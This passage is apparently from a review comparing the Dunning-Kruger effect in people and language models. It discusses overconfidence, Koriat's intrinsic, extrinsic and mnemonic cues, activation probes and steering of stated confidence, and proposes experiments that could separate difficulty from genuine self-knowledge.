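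Noise explains the change in overconfidence with difficulty better than it explains the models' average overconfidence of 9 points. Michael and colleagues attribute that average partly to the difficulty of the tests and partly to "unknown unknowns". A judge with no sign that it is missing a relevant fact can't lower its confidence to account for the gap.

Models may also have copied some habits from human writing. On LifeEval, the test about lifespans, 91.4% of the chat models' confidence ratings were multiples of 5, compared with 61.1% for the reasoning models. People round their estimates too, and Michael and colleagues regard the models' rounding as imitation. A model could pick up a typical level of confidence in the same way, without anything like the process that produces it in people.

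*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* leaves open whether the effect comes from the same cognitive mechanism in people and models, from different cognitive mechanisms, or purely from statistics. These possibilities overlap. A statistical explanation shows why forecasts that track results imperfectly produce the pattern, but it doesn't explain how the forecasts are generated, and that process may be quite different in a person and a model.

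They also argue that some explanations of the human effect, such as overly positive prior beliefs and a lack of incentive for accurate self-assessment, don't apply directly to models. But both have fairly close counterparts in models. On LifeEval, the models' ratings were consistent with a prior expectation of succeeding about two-thirds of the time. And a right-or-wrong reward gives a model no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

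### The cues behind a judgment

Another way to compare causes is to ask what information people and models use when they judge themselves. Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, examined how people predict whether they will remember something they are learning. He distinguished three kinds of cue:

- Intrinsic cues come from the material, such as how hard a pair of words looks.
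- Extrinsic cues come from the conditions, such as how often or how long someone has studied the pair.
- Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience of the task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind.

In four experiments with word pairs, the difficulty of a pair had similar effects on people's predictions and their later recall. Repetition and longer presentation affected predictions less than they affected recall. People therefore accounted well for how hard the material was, but not enough for how much they had studied it.

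So people also rely on the kind of information the difficulty-only program uses. The program shows that the familiar patterns can arise without self-knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish models from people, because many human predictions may work in much the same way.

Even with mnemonic cues, people can't observe their own memory directly. According to Koriat (1998), in *Metamemory*, they infer what they know from rules of thumb that generally work but sometimes fail badly. Ease of learning is one useful cue, since Koriat (2008) found that people remember easily learned items better.

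*Generative Chatbots AIn't Experts* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) applies this scheme to chatbots. As Cash and colleagues summarise the argument, chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues but lack mnemonic ones, which depend on feelings that a machine doesn't have. It is less clear whether they can use extrinsic cues, but they might respond to an instruction to take their time, for example.

Cash and colleagues see some support for this in their results, since ChatGPT and Gemini usually estimated their scores no more accurately after a task than before it. But Claude Haiku improved both times, which they say deserves further study. A model that estimates its total score poorly could also still give a useful signal about each answer.

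The argument combines two claims. The first is that chatbots have no feelings of ease or difficulty, and confidence ratings can't show whether this is true. The second, which researchers can test, is that chatbots have no information about how their own attempt is going beyond what the task reveals.

### Signals from the model's own attempt

Kirin tested whether a model's early reasoning reveals more than the difficulty of the question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs the same layers four times for each token. It answered artificial logic questions. Kirin then trained a probe on the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, using only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of .758, compared with .515 for predictions based on word probabilities.

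Much of this could have reflected question difficulty. On 1,164 further questions, word probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did. Kirin therefore compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs.

The activations therefore contained information about the particular attempt. But another language model, trained to read the same 48 tokens, did about as well as the probe, so much of that information was also visible in the text. The test was inconclusive on school mathematics problems and on a second version of the model, and Kirin didn't test whether the model itself uses the information.

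There is evidence that larger models use their confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o could answer or decline each of 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. Its confidence on the same question in an earlier round, measured from token probabilities, predicted this choice about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. The researchers measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 attempts with the options in different orders. Its choices therefore depended on something besides how hard the question usually was for it. That could be a sense of knowing the answer, or just a preference for whichever option was listed second.

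In another test of the confidence signal that Gemma 3 27B stores just after its answer, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the model's representation of the answer with an average from other trials. Confidence fell to the lowest category, even though the question was the same. Restoring the original activations at the line break after the answer brought back part of the confidence. A predictor based only on the question's difficulty would have given the same rating as before, though it takes little insight to give a scrambled answer a low rating.

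These results count against the claim that models can base their self-assessments only on the task. They also count against Steyvers and Peters's suggestion that models may not evaluate their own answers separately unless prompted, since the signal in Gemma was present before the request for a rating.

However, the signal does not closely resemble a feeling of ease, because it contains much more than the probabilities of the answer's words, which are perhaps the closest equivalent to how easily an answer came. Gemma seems to rate a finished answer more as a reader would. Models may therefore have information that serves the same purpose as a mnemonic cue, but get it differently from people.

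### Tests that could separate the explanations

Since the patterns fit so many explanations, researchers have to change something and see whether the pattern changes with it.

| Test | Question it could answer | Tried so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change an internal signal and observe stated confidence | What does stated confidence depend on? | Yes, but not with difficulty held constant |
| Match difficulty across domains | Is a domain gap only a difficulty gap? | Partly |
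| Compare self-prediction with prediction by another model | Does a model have information that others lack? | Yes, for facts and mathematics |
| Change the training reward | Does training produce the pattern? | Yes, for tasks with checkable answers |

Miao and Ungar shifted activations along a direction associated with high stated confidence. Stated confidence rose or fell roughly in proportion to the shift on mathematics, trivia, exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. In *Causal Evidence*, which used a similar shift, Gemma 3 27B declined 66.5% of questions when shifted furthest toward low confidence and 7.0% when shifted furthest toward high confidence. The researchers attribute about two-thirds of this effect to a change in confidence. But they measured that change partly by the probability of the "decline" option, and Gemma declines when that option is the most probable,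 so the supposed cause is nearly the same as the effect.

These experiments show that internal signals influence confidence, but the signals could still represent the difficulty of the question. Kumaran and colleagues transferred activations from a low-confidence trial to a high-confidence one. Because the two trials had different questions, the activations may have carried information about how hard the question was rather than how doubtful the answer was. A sharper test would swap activations between a right and a wrong answer to the same question. If stated confidence followed the swap, the question's difficulty could not explain the change.

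If a gap in self-knowledge between two domains comes only from difficulty, it should disappear when the model succeeds equally often in both. Ackerman found no significant difference in self-knowledge between equally hard sets of factual and reasoning questions, but nobody has made such a comparison between verifiable and open-ended work.

Matching the mix of difficulty across domains would not be enough to show self-knowledge. The three rows in the program's table have the same mix and still differ in AUROC, because difficulty is easier to see in some rows than in others. Researchers would also need an outside model to rate each question's difficulty from its wording. If its ratings showed the same gap between domains, the gap would probably come from the questions.

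Ashuach and colleagues found that a model's own activations predicted its success slightly better than another model's activations did on facts, but not in mathematics. They left coding and common sense for later work. Xiao and colleagues provide some evidence from writing database queries, a task close to coding. A predictor trained on the records of several models was better at judging Qwen 2.5 7B's queries than one trained only on that model's record (an AUROC of .891 against .838), and the result for Llama 3.1 8B was similar (.929 against .901). The broader predictor had more examples to learn from, but its success suggests that models tend to fail at this task in similar ways.

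Models seem to have a clearer advantage in predicting their own behaviour than in predicting their own success. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict what it would do in other cases, and helped more than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held for every model family tested, including Gemma 3, which does not reason at length before answering. However, a model could be good at predicting how it will answer but poor at predicting whether the answer will be right.

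Training with a penalty for inaccurate confidence changes both calibration and discrimination, so researchers are partly measuring how the model was trained to report its confidence. Steyvers and Peters point out that such training can improve both in models. In people, feedback can improve calibration, but there is no evidence that it improves discrimination. The models' gains are also narrow. A model that learns to rate single answers doesn't get better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to get right. One would expect it to if training had improved a general sense of its own ability.

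The code-model researchers propose another use of training, which is to test Kruger and Dunning's idea that doing a task well and judging one's own performance take the same skill. If the idea holds for models, training that improves performance should also improve self-assessment. They left this test for future work, but Damani and colleagues already have relevant results. Training with a right-or-wrong reward made their model much better at mathematics, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than before. However, the model may have had better information than it reported.

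Koriat's experiments suggest a more direct way to compare people and models, which none of the studies reviewed here has tried. Researchers could train a model on new facts, repeating some more often than others, and then ask it how likely it is to recall each one. People underestimate how much repetition improves their recall. If the model's predictions rose with repetition as much as its recall did, it would be using evidence that people underuse. If they rose less, the wording of the questions would be a less likely explanation for the resemblance to people, because an outsider would find the questions about frequently and rarely repeated facts equally difficult.
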